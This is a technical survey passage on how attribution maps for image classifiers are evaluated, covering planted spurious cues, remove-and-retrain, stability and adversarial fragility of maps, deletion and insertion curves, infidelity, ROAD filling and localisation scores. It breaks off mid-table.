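They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species with $r = 0.5$. Each network had one of five cues: blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of altered colour, a stripe of noise or a watermark. About 70 per cent of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, and for these they expected the altered region to receive close to 100 per cent of the attribution. None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates each feature's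 average contribution when features are added in different orders, did best. When the region covered 40 per cent of the image, SHAP gave it 69 per cent of the attribution on average, compared with 40 per cent for a random map. The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

The expected share of 100 per cent is too strict, however, because accuracy depends on decisions and most maps explain scores. Suppose a network predicts the positive class when

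$$10c + 0.1\,(x_1 + \dots + x_{90}) > 0$$

where the cue $c$ is 1 or −1 and the other 90 pixels range from −1 to 1. Those pixels can move the score by at most 9, so the cue settles every decision and accuracy is 100 per cent. Yet the gradient map correctly gives the cue only 10/19, or 53 per cent, of the attribution. A shortfall is therefore not always an error, although such a map would be of limited use to someone looking for the cue.

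Other results are harder to explain this way. The networks must have relied more on the cue as their accuracy rose during training, but for most combinations of method and cue, the share of attribution given to the cue rose only slightly or erratically. More visible cues also did not consistently receive more attribution, except with SHAP on watermarks.

Zhou and colleagues also varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1, so that both the cue and the bird could matter. They took the expected share from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. In a perfect network, adding the cue to nothing raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. Adding it after the original content raises accuracy by at least $1 - r$. The average of the two gains, divided by the total gain of 0.5, gives the cue a share of at least

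$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.5 + (1-r)\big)}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

At $r = 0.8$, the cue should receive at least 70 per cent of the attribution. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell clearly as $r$ rose, but not the share it gave to other cues. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because SHAP divides up the output for one image, while the formula divides up accuracy across a dataset.

### Cues that the user does not know about

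Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps would help someone who, unlike the researchers in these experiments, didn't already know which spurious signal to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images in one class.

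To confirm that a network used the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If this moved more than 85 per cent of them to the cue's class, they called the network spurious. A normal network had to stay below 10 per cent for every class and cue. They then compared maps by SSIM. For the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age, the results were:

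| Comparison | Better if | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, tagged image: map against an ideal map of the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Untagged image: map from the spurious network against map from the normal one | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network, tagged image: map against an ideal map of the tag | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

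Guided Backpropagation marked the tag best when the network used it, but it also came closest to marking the tag when the network did not use it. False alarms were worse on the dog photographs, where the gradient's similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 for the spurious network and 0.76 for the normal one, so the score could not be used to distinguish the two. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. *Feature salience* (2026) studied watermarks and lightness and concluded that a feature's salience affects explanations more than its usefulness for the task does, which would account for such false alarms.

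The middle row represents a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. By their own scale, the similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods is weak, so the maps did differ, but a user with a single network has no normal one to compare it with. A faithful map may also have little to show when the tag is absent.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a white square in the corner of the image. On images with the square, the highest point of the map fell inside the 5 × 5 corner region in 96 per cent of cases for a saliency map and 100 per cent for Grad-CAM. On images without it, the figures were 56 and 92 per cent. A user who saw many maps peak in an empty corner would have reason to investigate. However, the square was always in the same position, which makes its absence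 easier to locate than that of a blur or a moving watermark.

People did not make good use of the maps in either study by Adebayo and colleagues. In the 2020 study, 54 participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both.

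In a 2022 study, some of the 200 participants were told about possible spurious cues, but the others were not. For networks that relied on such cues, the median rating with SmoothGrad was 3 in both groups, compared with 4 when no explanation was shown. Only informed participants using TCAV, which measures how much a concept named in advance affects a class, clearly rejected the spurious network, giving it a median rating of 2. These results concern the maps' usefulness, and a faithful map could still fail to persuade people.

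*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common score for different types of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

Later experiments vary the cue's strength. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) planted a watermark in different shares of the zebra images used to train a horse-or-zebra classifier. With about a quarter of them watermarked, the watermark's average rank in the saliency maps was about 2.3 among 12 image segments, while accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test images with and without it. When the network had learned only the watermark, the rank was 1.5 and the difference was 50 points. The maps therefore revealed the cue even when its effect on accuracy was small.

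*Hide and Seek* (2026) added coloured blocks, one colour per class, to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images. As the networks relied more on the blocks, their accuracy on clean images fell, and so did the attribution that the paper's method gave to real concepts in the image. The correlation between accuracy and this attribution was 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. The correlation can be calculated without specifying what share of attribution the blocks should receive, but it shows only that attribution moves in the right direction.

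### Removing pixels and retraining

Planted cues say little about networks trained on ordinary data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test for these, called remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with the average colour.
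3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other shares and several training runs, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels.

Removing the highest-ranked pixels should reduce accuracy more when the ranking is better. Retraining matters because an ordinary network has not been trained on images with many blank pixels. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68 per cent on ImageNet. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the pixels at random, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent without retraining and to 63.53 per cent with it. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network.

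They also tested a linear model on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the uninformative features at the top, and removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75 per cent of the features and began removing the informative ones.

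On ImageNet and on datasets of food and birds, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random ranking at every share of pixels removed, from 10 to 90 per cent. SmoothGrad did no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better, and their masks seemed to remove whole objects.

### What a loss of accuracy shows

The retrained network differs from the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. They also acknowledge that if accuracy holds, the remaining pixels may contain the same information as the removed ones.

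Zhou and colleagues describe how such redundancy can make ROAR penalise a correct map. Suppose a network uses only feature $x_1$, and $x_2$ predicts the label equally well. A faithful map marks $x_1$. When $x_1$ is removed, a new network trained on the changed data learns to use $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so ROAR rates the map as uninformative. The same problem arises for the polar bear classifier that relies on snow, because a new network trained without the snow can learn to recognise the bear.

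Hooker and colleagues expect redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once all the equivalent features have been removed. This works if the ranking eventually reaches all of them. But a map that correctly gives $x_2$ no attribution can still score worse than a random ranking, which may remove both features sooner.

A drop in accuracy is not secure evidence either. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which used a trained network to choose them. The accuracy after retraining was:

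| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Removing scattered pixels lowers accuracy only slightly because neighbouring pixels contain similar information, whereas removing a rectangle can erase a whole bird. ROAR therefore favours maps whose high scores lie close together. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet when Song and colleagues blurred existing maps, accuracy fell further in 76 of 81 comparisons. Across unblurred methods, a simple measure of mask fragmentation explained 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed.

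They also give a proof by example, restated here in terms of accuracy. An image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first. Half of all networks rely on the first pixel and half, mistakenly, on the second. A faithful method marks whichever pixel the network uses. After that pixel is removed, a retrained network has 50 per cent accuracy if it was the first pixel and 100 per cent if it was the second, an average of 75 per cent. A map that always marks the first pixel gives 50 per cent every time, so it gets the better ROAR score even though it contains no information about any network.

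This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because ROAR rewards removing whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had raised the same suspicion about Grad-CAM, which did slightly better than the method it proposed. After smoothing, the proposed method performed about as well as Grad-CAM. Randomly scattered pixels are therefore a poor baseline for a smooth map, and a random block would be fairer.

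The mask can also bias the test in the opposite direction by revealing the class. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right, masking the pixels a good map highlights removes the object, but the new network can still classify the image from the position of the gap. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 85 per cent on the full images.

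This leak makes the results inconsistent. Attribution methods should rank similarly whether the least or the most important pixels are removed first, but with a fixed fill colour the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. It rose to 0.61 when Rong and colleagues filled the gaps with a noisy blend of neighbouring pixels, which hides the mask better. But their fill did not remove the preference for smooth maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps also improved scores in 78 of 81 comparisons on the benchmark that uses this fill.

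The signs of the attribution scores also affect the evaluation. Pixels that count against a class often lie on the object, and a signed ranking removes them last. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) finds that these remaining pixels reveal the object and distort the evaluation result. That may be why squaring the attribution scores, which discards their signs, was enough to lift Hooker and colleagues' three basic methods slightly above random ranking.

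### Cost and strength of evidence

| Design | New networks needed | What a poor result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label randomisation | One for each architecture and dataset | The map does not depend on the learned link between image and label | Whether the map is correct, or merely varies between training runs |
| Planted cue with reassigned labels | One for each cue and dataset | The map gives little weight to evidence that decides the predictions | Whether the method works for other cues and ordinary networks |
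| Remove and retrain | Several for each attribution method and share removed | A new network can do without the marked pixels | Whether the original network used them |

Networks trained with shuffled labels or planted cues can be reused to test any number of attribution methods, but ROAR needs new networks for each method because each method produces different masks. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs for eight methods and used CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have required too much computation.

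Planting cues and reassigning labels gives the most direct evidence of the three designs, because only then do researchers know what determines the predictions. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method this way before applying it to the network of interest. The test is most informative when the planted cue resembles one that people worry the network relies on, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray.

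ROAR is still used. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30 per cent after half the pixels were removed, lower than for any competing method. It concludes that its method most accurately identifies the features essential to the model's decisions. Because smooth masks tend to score better on ROAR, that conclusion needs a measure of how fragmented each method's masks were, which Song and colleagues recommend reporting alongside the score.

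*AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies ROAR to tables of income and credit data, where training takes little compute. It averages the attributions over all the training examples and removes the same columns from every row, so the mask cannot reveal an individual's class. Tables also have no neighbouring pixels from which a model could infer the removed values, although it can still infer them from correlated columns. Because the ranking is averaged, it does not test the explanation of any single prediction.

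## Changing the input

Researchers can check the map of a single prediction by changing the image but not the trained network. Some changes, such as adding faint noise that hardly affects the class score, should not alter the map. Others, such as deleting the cat from a photograph, should lower the score, and the size of the drop should be predictable from a faithful map.

### Measuring stability

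*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduces max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the image moves a distance of at most $r$. They estimate it by sampling nearby images at random and keeping the largest change, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, instead divide the change in the map by the change in the image:

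$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert y-x\rVert \le \epsilon}\;\frac{\lVert \phi(y)-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert y-x\rVert}$$

The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the attribution map per unit of change in the image, measured over nearby images. If that ratio is at most 3, the map cannot change by more than 0.3 within a distance of 0.1. The estimate therefore gives an upper bound on max-sensitivity, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. For example, the gradient of a single ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero. Between inputs of −0.001 and 0.001, the ratio is 1 / 0.002 = 500, and it grows without limit as the two inputs approach each other, while max-sensitivity stays at 1.

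Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that every method they tried on handwritten digits was unstable, LIME most of all. They attribute LIME's greater instability to its use of large patches. Its random sampling may also contribute, since two runs on nearly identical images can give different explanations, and dividing that difference by the tiny distance between the images gives a huge ratio. To find the nearby image with the largest ratio, they used 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, so the comparison probably understated LIME's instability.

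A change that people can hardly see in a photograph of a bull mastiff moved the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but completely changed the gradient map.

Neither measure has an ideal value. A map that is the same for every image gets a perfect score on both, and smoothing can improve the score of any other map. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz ratio of SmoothGrad is at most the network's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the added noise. Doubling the noise halves this limit, whatever the network has learned.

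### A shift that the network cancels

A nearby image may still matter slightly to the network. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed a change that provably does not. They add a constant $m$ to every image and subtract $w^\top m$ from the bias of each unit in the first layer:

$$w^\top(x+m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Everything after the first layer is then identical, so the two networks compute the same function on their respective images. A linear model with two pixels and weights of 2 and 1 shows what can happen to the map:

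| | Original | Shifted by −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Bias | 0 | 3 |
| Class score | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |

Gradient times input first credits the whole score to pixel 1, then gives that pixel nothing.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, while gradient times input and a version of LRP did not. SmoothGrad passed only when the method it averaged passed. Integrated Gradients passed with a black baseline and failed with a baseline of zeros.

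The last failure occurs because zero means white in the shifted images, so the two maps compare the digit with different backgrounds. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern, and Integrated Gradients failed with the black baseline too, because they defined black as the lowest pixel value in the dataset. If they had shifted the baseline along with the images, the difference $(x+m)-(x'+m)$ would have stayed the same and the method would have passed. For Integrated Gradients, the test shows that the baseline has to represent the same image when the encoding changes. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, and Kindermans and colleagues could choose a shift that made a drawing of a cat appear in its map of a digit.

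A method that uses only the weights and activations easily passes, since the shift changes neither. Guided Backpropagation passes even though its maps hardly depend on the upper layers.

### Attacks on maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for the worst small change on purpose:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted class}$$

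The first condition limits the change in each pixel value to $\epsilon$. The function $D$ measures the damage to the map and has three versions. One increases as the scores of the top-ranked pixels fall, another as the map's centre of mass moves further from its original position, and the third as the scores rise in a region that the attacker chooses. The attack takes up to 300 small steps in directions that increase $D$.

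"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" made small changes to 512 photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly, with the aim of altering their attribution maps. The predicted class never changed and the confidence changed little, but the maps from the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all became very different. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the changes moved the attribution from the truck to a cloud above it. The Integrated Gradients maps were the hardest to alter.

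Random changes also disrupted the maps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 (pixel values usually run from 0 to 255), fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The maps kept their overall shape and look more stable than this figure suggests, because a highlight that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss.

Their explanation of the attacks starts from how fast the gradient changes. For a small $\delta$, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. In a model with a single smooth unit, $S = g(w^\top x)$, the gradient changes in proportion to $w^\top\delta$. An attacker who moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight makes this equal to $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. With 50,176 equal weights whose squares add up to 1, the sum is 224,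 so many invisible changes add up to a large one. But every pixel's attribution in this model grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Moving attribution from a truck to a cloud requires several units with different weights.

### When an unstable map is correct

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability they found to the network, because the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at the exact image it is given, both before and after the attack.

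A function of one input makes the argument concrete:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

In $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the sine term changes the output by at most 0.01, but the gradient is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11 within a distance of about 0.003. The gradient is correct at every point but extremely unstable. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $f(x)$, which is also correct and hardly changes over that distance. Checking that the output stays the same, as Nauta and colleagues advise, is therefore not enough to show that a gradient map should stay the same.

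Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think how stable a map should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a network wants to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the images needs the features that the network uses consistently, and may want a map that is more stable than the network. Only the first aim is faithfulness at a single image. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, want maps to stay much the same under small changes that don't alter the decision, and to change markedly when an attack does alter it.

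A proposal from December 2025 tries to separate a method's instability from the network's. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that existing measures treat two images as similar because they look similar, although the network may disagree. In one of their examples, about half of the images with faint random noise changed class. They count an image $\tilde{x}$ as similar to $x$ only if the network also gives it a similar score for the predicted class:

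$$|S_c(x) - S_c(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \tilde{x}-x\rVert_2 \le \rho$$

Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, is the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such images. They generate the images with a generative adversarial network trained on about 1,500 copies of the original. It consists of one network that makes images and another that is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

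One study compared a well-trained and a poorly trained network on each of three datasets. Under an older sensitivity measure, Integrated Gradients ranked last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth for the poorly trained one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

If the measure captures something about the methods, it should order them consistently, but a consistent order does not show that the order is right. A constant map still gets a perfect score. Two images can also have equal class scores for different reasons, one because of a cat's ears and the other because of its stripes, and then their maps should differ. The limit on the change in class score is also loose, since the experiments used a $\delta$ of 5 logits. As printed, the training formula penalises images whose score has fallen by less than $\delta$ but not those whose score has fallen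 by more, which is the reverse of the definition. However, Kiourti and colleagues report that the generated images stayed within the limit.

### Deletion and insertion curves

For changes that should matter, the usual tests are deletion and insertion, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. The deletion test removes pixels or patches in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If $x_{-k}$ is the image without its $k$ top-ranked patches out of $n$, the score is the area under the resulting curve:

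$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{P_c(x_{-(k-1)}) + P_c(x_{-k})}{2}$$

A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the patches in the same order. Its area has the same formula, with $x_{+k}$ as the blurred image after $k$ patches have been restored. Here, a larger area is better.

Suppose a photograph of a cat has four patches: the cat's head, its body, some grass and some sky. The probabilities below are invented.

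| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking: head, body, grass, sky | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Bad ranking: sky, grass, body, head | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The first and last values count half, so the area is (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.00) / 4 = 0.25 for the good ranking and (0.45 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.00) / 4 = 0.70 for the bad ranking.

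Insertion that starts from blank patches instead of blurred ones needs no new measurements, because it produces the same images as deleting the least important patches first, in reverse order. Restoring the head, body, grass and sky in turn gives the images of the second row in reverse, so the good ranking has an insertion area of 0.70. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports its main deletion score with the least important patches deleted first, so a larger area is better.

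Petsiuk and colleagues used the deletion and insertion tests to evaluate RISE, their attribution method. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. On ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. But RISE dims pixels towards zero to build its map, and the deletion test sets pixels to zero. If the network reacts unusually to blank areas, that reaction affects both the map and the score, which gives RISE an advantage over methods that don't blank out pixels.

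*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. It prefers deletion because the image stays close to the real one in the first steps. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that insertion tends to favour broader maps, and it does not rank methods by insertion alone.

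*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. In the example, this gives 0.45 for the good ranking and −0.45 for the bad one. When both tests use the same fill, the subtraction also cancels any drop in probability that depends only on the number of blank patches. The drop doesn't cancel if some blank patches disturb the network more than others.

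*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists other choices that affect the result: the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the curve follows the predicted class or the true one. Using a probability instead of the class score also affects the result, since deleting the dog from the cat-and-dog photograph can raise the probability of "tiger cat".

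### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the scores, while infidelity also depends on their size. Subtracting a perturbation $I$ from the image changes the model's output, and infidelity is the average squared difference between the actual change and the change predicted from the scores.

The four patches show the difference. Suppose that a map gives them contributions of 0.50, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The sum of the removed contributions is the predicted fall, and the probabilities above give the actual fall:

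| Patches removed | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Head and body | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.0025 |
| Grass and sky | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |

The average error is about 0.004. Halving every contribution does not change the ranking or either curve, but it raises the average error to about 0.081.

The result depends heavily on the choice of $I$, so a ranking by infidelity partly reflects which changes the evaluator considers important. Yeh and colleagues prove that if $I$ changes one pixel at a time by a tiny amount, the best map approaches the gradient. If $I$ is always the whole difference between the image and a baseline, every map that satisfies completeness is optimal, even one that credits the entire score to a single corner pixel.

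To see whether infidelity agrees with a known answer, they built images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network that relied on the picture and one that relied on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from the maps which half a network had used:

| Map | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
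| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map optimised for low infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The methods rank in the order that infidelity predicts, but the results for the three established methods are all close to chance. The optimised map had an advantage because Yeh and colleagues defined $I$ as the removal of one half of the image, which is what the participants had to identify.

They also report that SmoothGrad improves both stability and infidelity. On MNIST, it lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, where they multiplied the maps by the input, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

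Kiourti and colleagues found the opposite for SmoothGrad, which was the second most stable but the least faithful of the methods they tested. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the summed scores of removed pixels and the fall in output. This measure favours Integrated Gradients over SmoothGrad, because Integrated Gradients scores are contributions to the output, while SmoothGrad scores are effects per unit of change in the input. Yeh and colleagues warn that the two kinds of map should be compared separately.

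### When the altered image looks strange

Deletion, insertion and infidelity all rely on the assumption that a fall in the output reflects lost evidence. That assumption can be false because a photograph with black patches is an off-distribution input, and the network may respond to the patches themselves. For example, blanking out the sky in the cat photograph might leave a dark rectangle that the network classifies as a television. The bad ranking might then give probabilities of 0.90, 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.00, for an area of 0.29. This would be almost as good as the area for the correct ranking, even though the sky is not evidence for a cat.

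Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiments showed how large this effect can be. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) still reports deletion and insertion because they need no annotated objects, but it treats both as imperfect because they test the model on images unlike those it was trained on.

The colour used to replace pixels also biases the test towards particular pixels. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, point out that painting pixels black changes bright pixels a lot but dark ones hardly at all. An attribution map that correctly marks a black dog will therefore score badly.

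Petsiuk and colleagues chose blurring for insertion to reduce such artefacts. If an oval piece of the photograph appears on a plain grey canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon. A blurred canvas avoids the sharp edges that suggest a balloon, and all methods scored higher with it. They kept a constant colour for deletion because blurring a small patch often leaves enough evidence for a good classifier to identify what it contained.

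Hsieh and colleagues change pixels instead of removing them. They look for the smallest change, confined to a set of pixels, that makes the network choose another class. If the ranking is faithful, this change should be small for the top-ranked pixels and large for the rest. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for modern networks, so they use an attack that gives an upper bound. Kiourti and colleagues object that the result depends on how well the network resists attacks, and they measured much smaller minimum changes in well-trained networks than in poorly trained ones. Scores from different networks are therefore hard to compare, but this matters less when comparing methods on the same network.

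### Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels

ROAD (remove and debias), from Rong and colleagues, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours are 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel becomes 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the filled pixels from their exact averages.

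Rong and colleagues trained a separate network to spot the filled pixels. It made almost no mistakes when the fill was a fixed colour, and many more with ROAD's fill. They then compared rankings of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, with 1 meaning that two rankings agree completely:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| With and without retraining, most important pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
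| With and without retraining, least important pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Most and least important pixels first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |

They conclude that retraining is no longer necessary. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for remove-and-retrain on the same hardware.

The agreement shows that the unfamiliar look of the images no longer drives the rankings, at least on small photographs. The rankings could still be wrong, because both procedures could share a fault, such as the preference for smooth maps that Song and colleagues found with this fill. An average of neighbours is also a poor substitute for a large missing region. If the whole cat is removed, the equations spread the colours at the edge of the hole across it, leaving a smooth smear that doesn't look like part of a real photograph.

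*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) instead regenerates the input after a deletion and compares the result with deleting the same amount at random. A generator can fill a large hole more convincingly, but Hsieh and colleagues warn that its biases then affect the test. If it learned from photographs in which cats usually sit on lawns, it may fill a gap in a lawn with a new cat.

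### Counting only changes the model was trained on

Another solution is to train the model to expect missing inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this part of the definition of faithfulness. They call an attribution faithful, for a given set of interventions, under two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the change in output that the attribution predicts is within a tolerance $\xi$ of the change that actually occurs, $|\Delta S - \hat{\Delta} S| \le \xi$.
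- **Validity:** the model's training included such interventions or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Agreement is similar to infidelity, but it limits each error instead of averaging them. The validity requirement is new, and it rules out most of the tests above. Blanking out patches of a photograph is not a valid intervention on an ordinary image classifier, so under this definition a deletion score, good or bad, would not count as evidence about faithfulness.

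Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues' own text-generating model, was trained to restore random words that had been replaced with a special mask token. Text with a masked word therefore resembles its training data, so they remove a word by masking it and define the word's attribution as the resulting change in the output. Remove-and-retrain also matches the training data to the altered inputs, but it requires training a new network, whereas masking tests the model that people use.

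The attribution for a single word always matches the change in output when that word is removed, because the attribution is the measured effect of removing it. The match can fail for groups of words. If "cat" and "feline" both appear in a sentence, removing either may change nothing while removing both changes the output completely, which the sum of the two separate effects would not predict. Training on random masks also doesn't guarantee that the model has seen all kinds of mask equally often, since a mask that removes exactly the most informative words will rarely occur by chance.

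The same idea could apply to images if developers trained classifiers with patches masked out. Users of an existing classifier would have to retrain it or accept a test with kinds of images it wasn't trained on.

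## Comparing the map with a small object region

In a localisation test, researchers compare the attribution map with a region that people have marked, such as a box around a bird. They don't change the photograph or the classifier.

### Four scores for agreement

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game to test whether maps pick out the right object in a crowded scene. For each object class in a photograph, researchers compute a map and find its highest-scoring pixel. If that pixel lies on an object of the class, the map counts as a hit; otherwise it counts as a miss. Accuracy is the fraction of hits for each class, averaged over the classes.

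The pointing game uses only one pixel of each map. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defines two scores that use more. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the reference region $G$:

$$\mathrm{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} R_i}{\sum_{i} R_i}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The energy-based pointing game is the same calculation for a map without negative scores, and despite its name it ignores where the peak is. Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. If the region contains $K$ pixels and $P_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels in the image, then

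$$\mathrm{Rank} = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{K}$$

To measure box overlap, researchers keep the map's pixels above a threshold and draw the tightest box around them. They then compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area this box shares with the annotated box divided by the total area the two cover. An IoU above 0.5 usually counts as a success.

Suppose an image is a row of ten pixels and a bird fills the first three. The map's scores are 5, 2, 0, 3 and then six zeros.

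| Score | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
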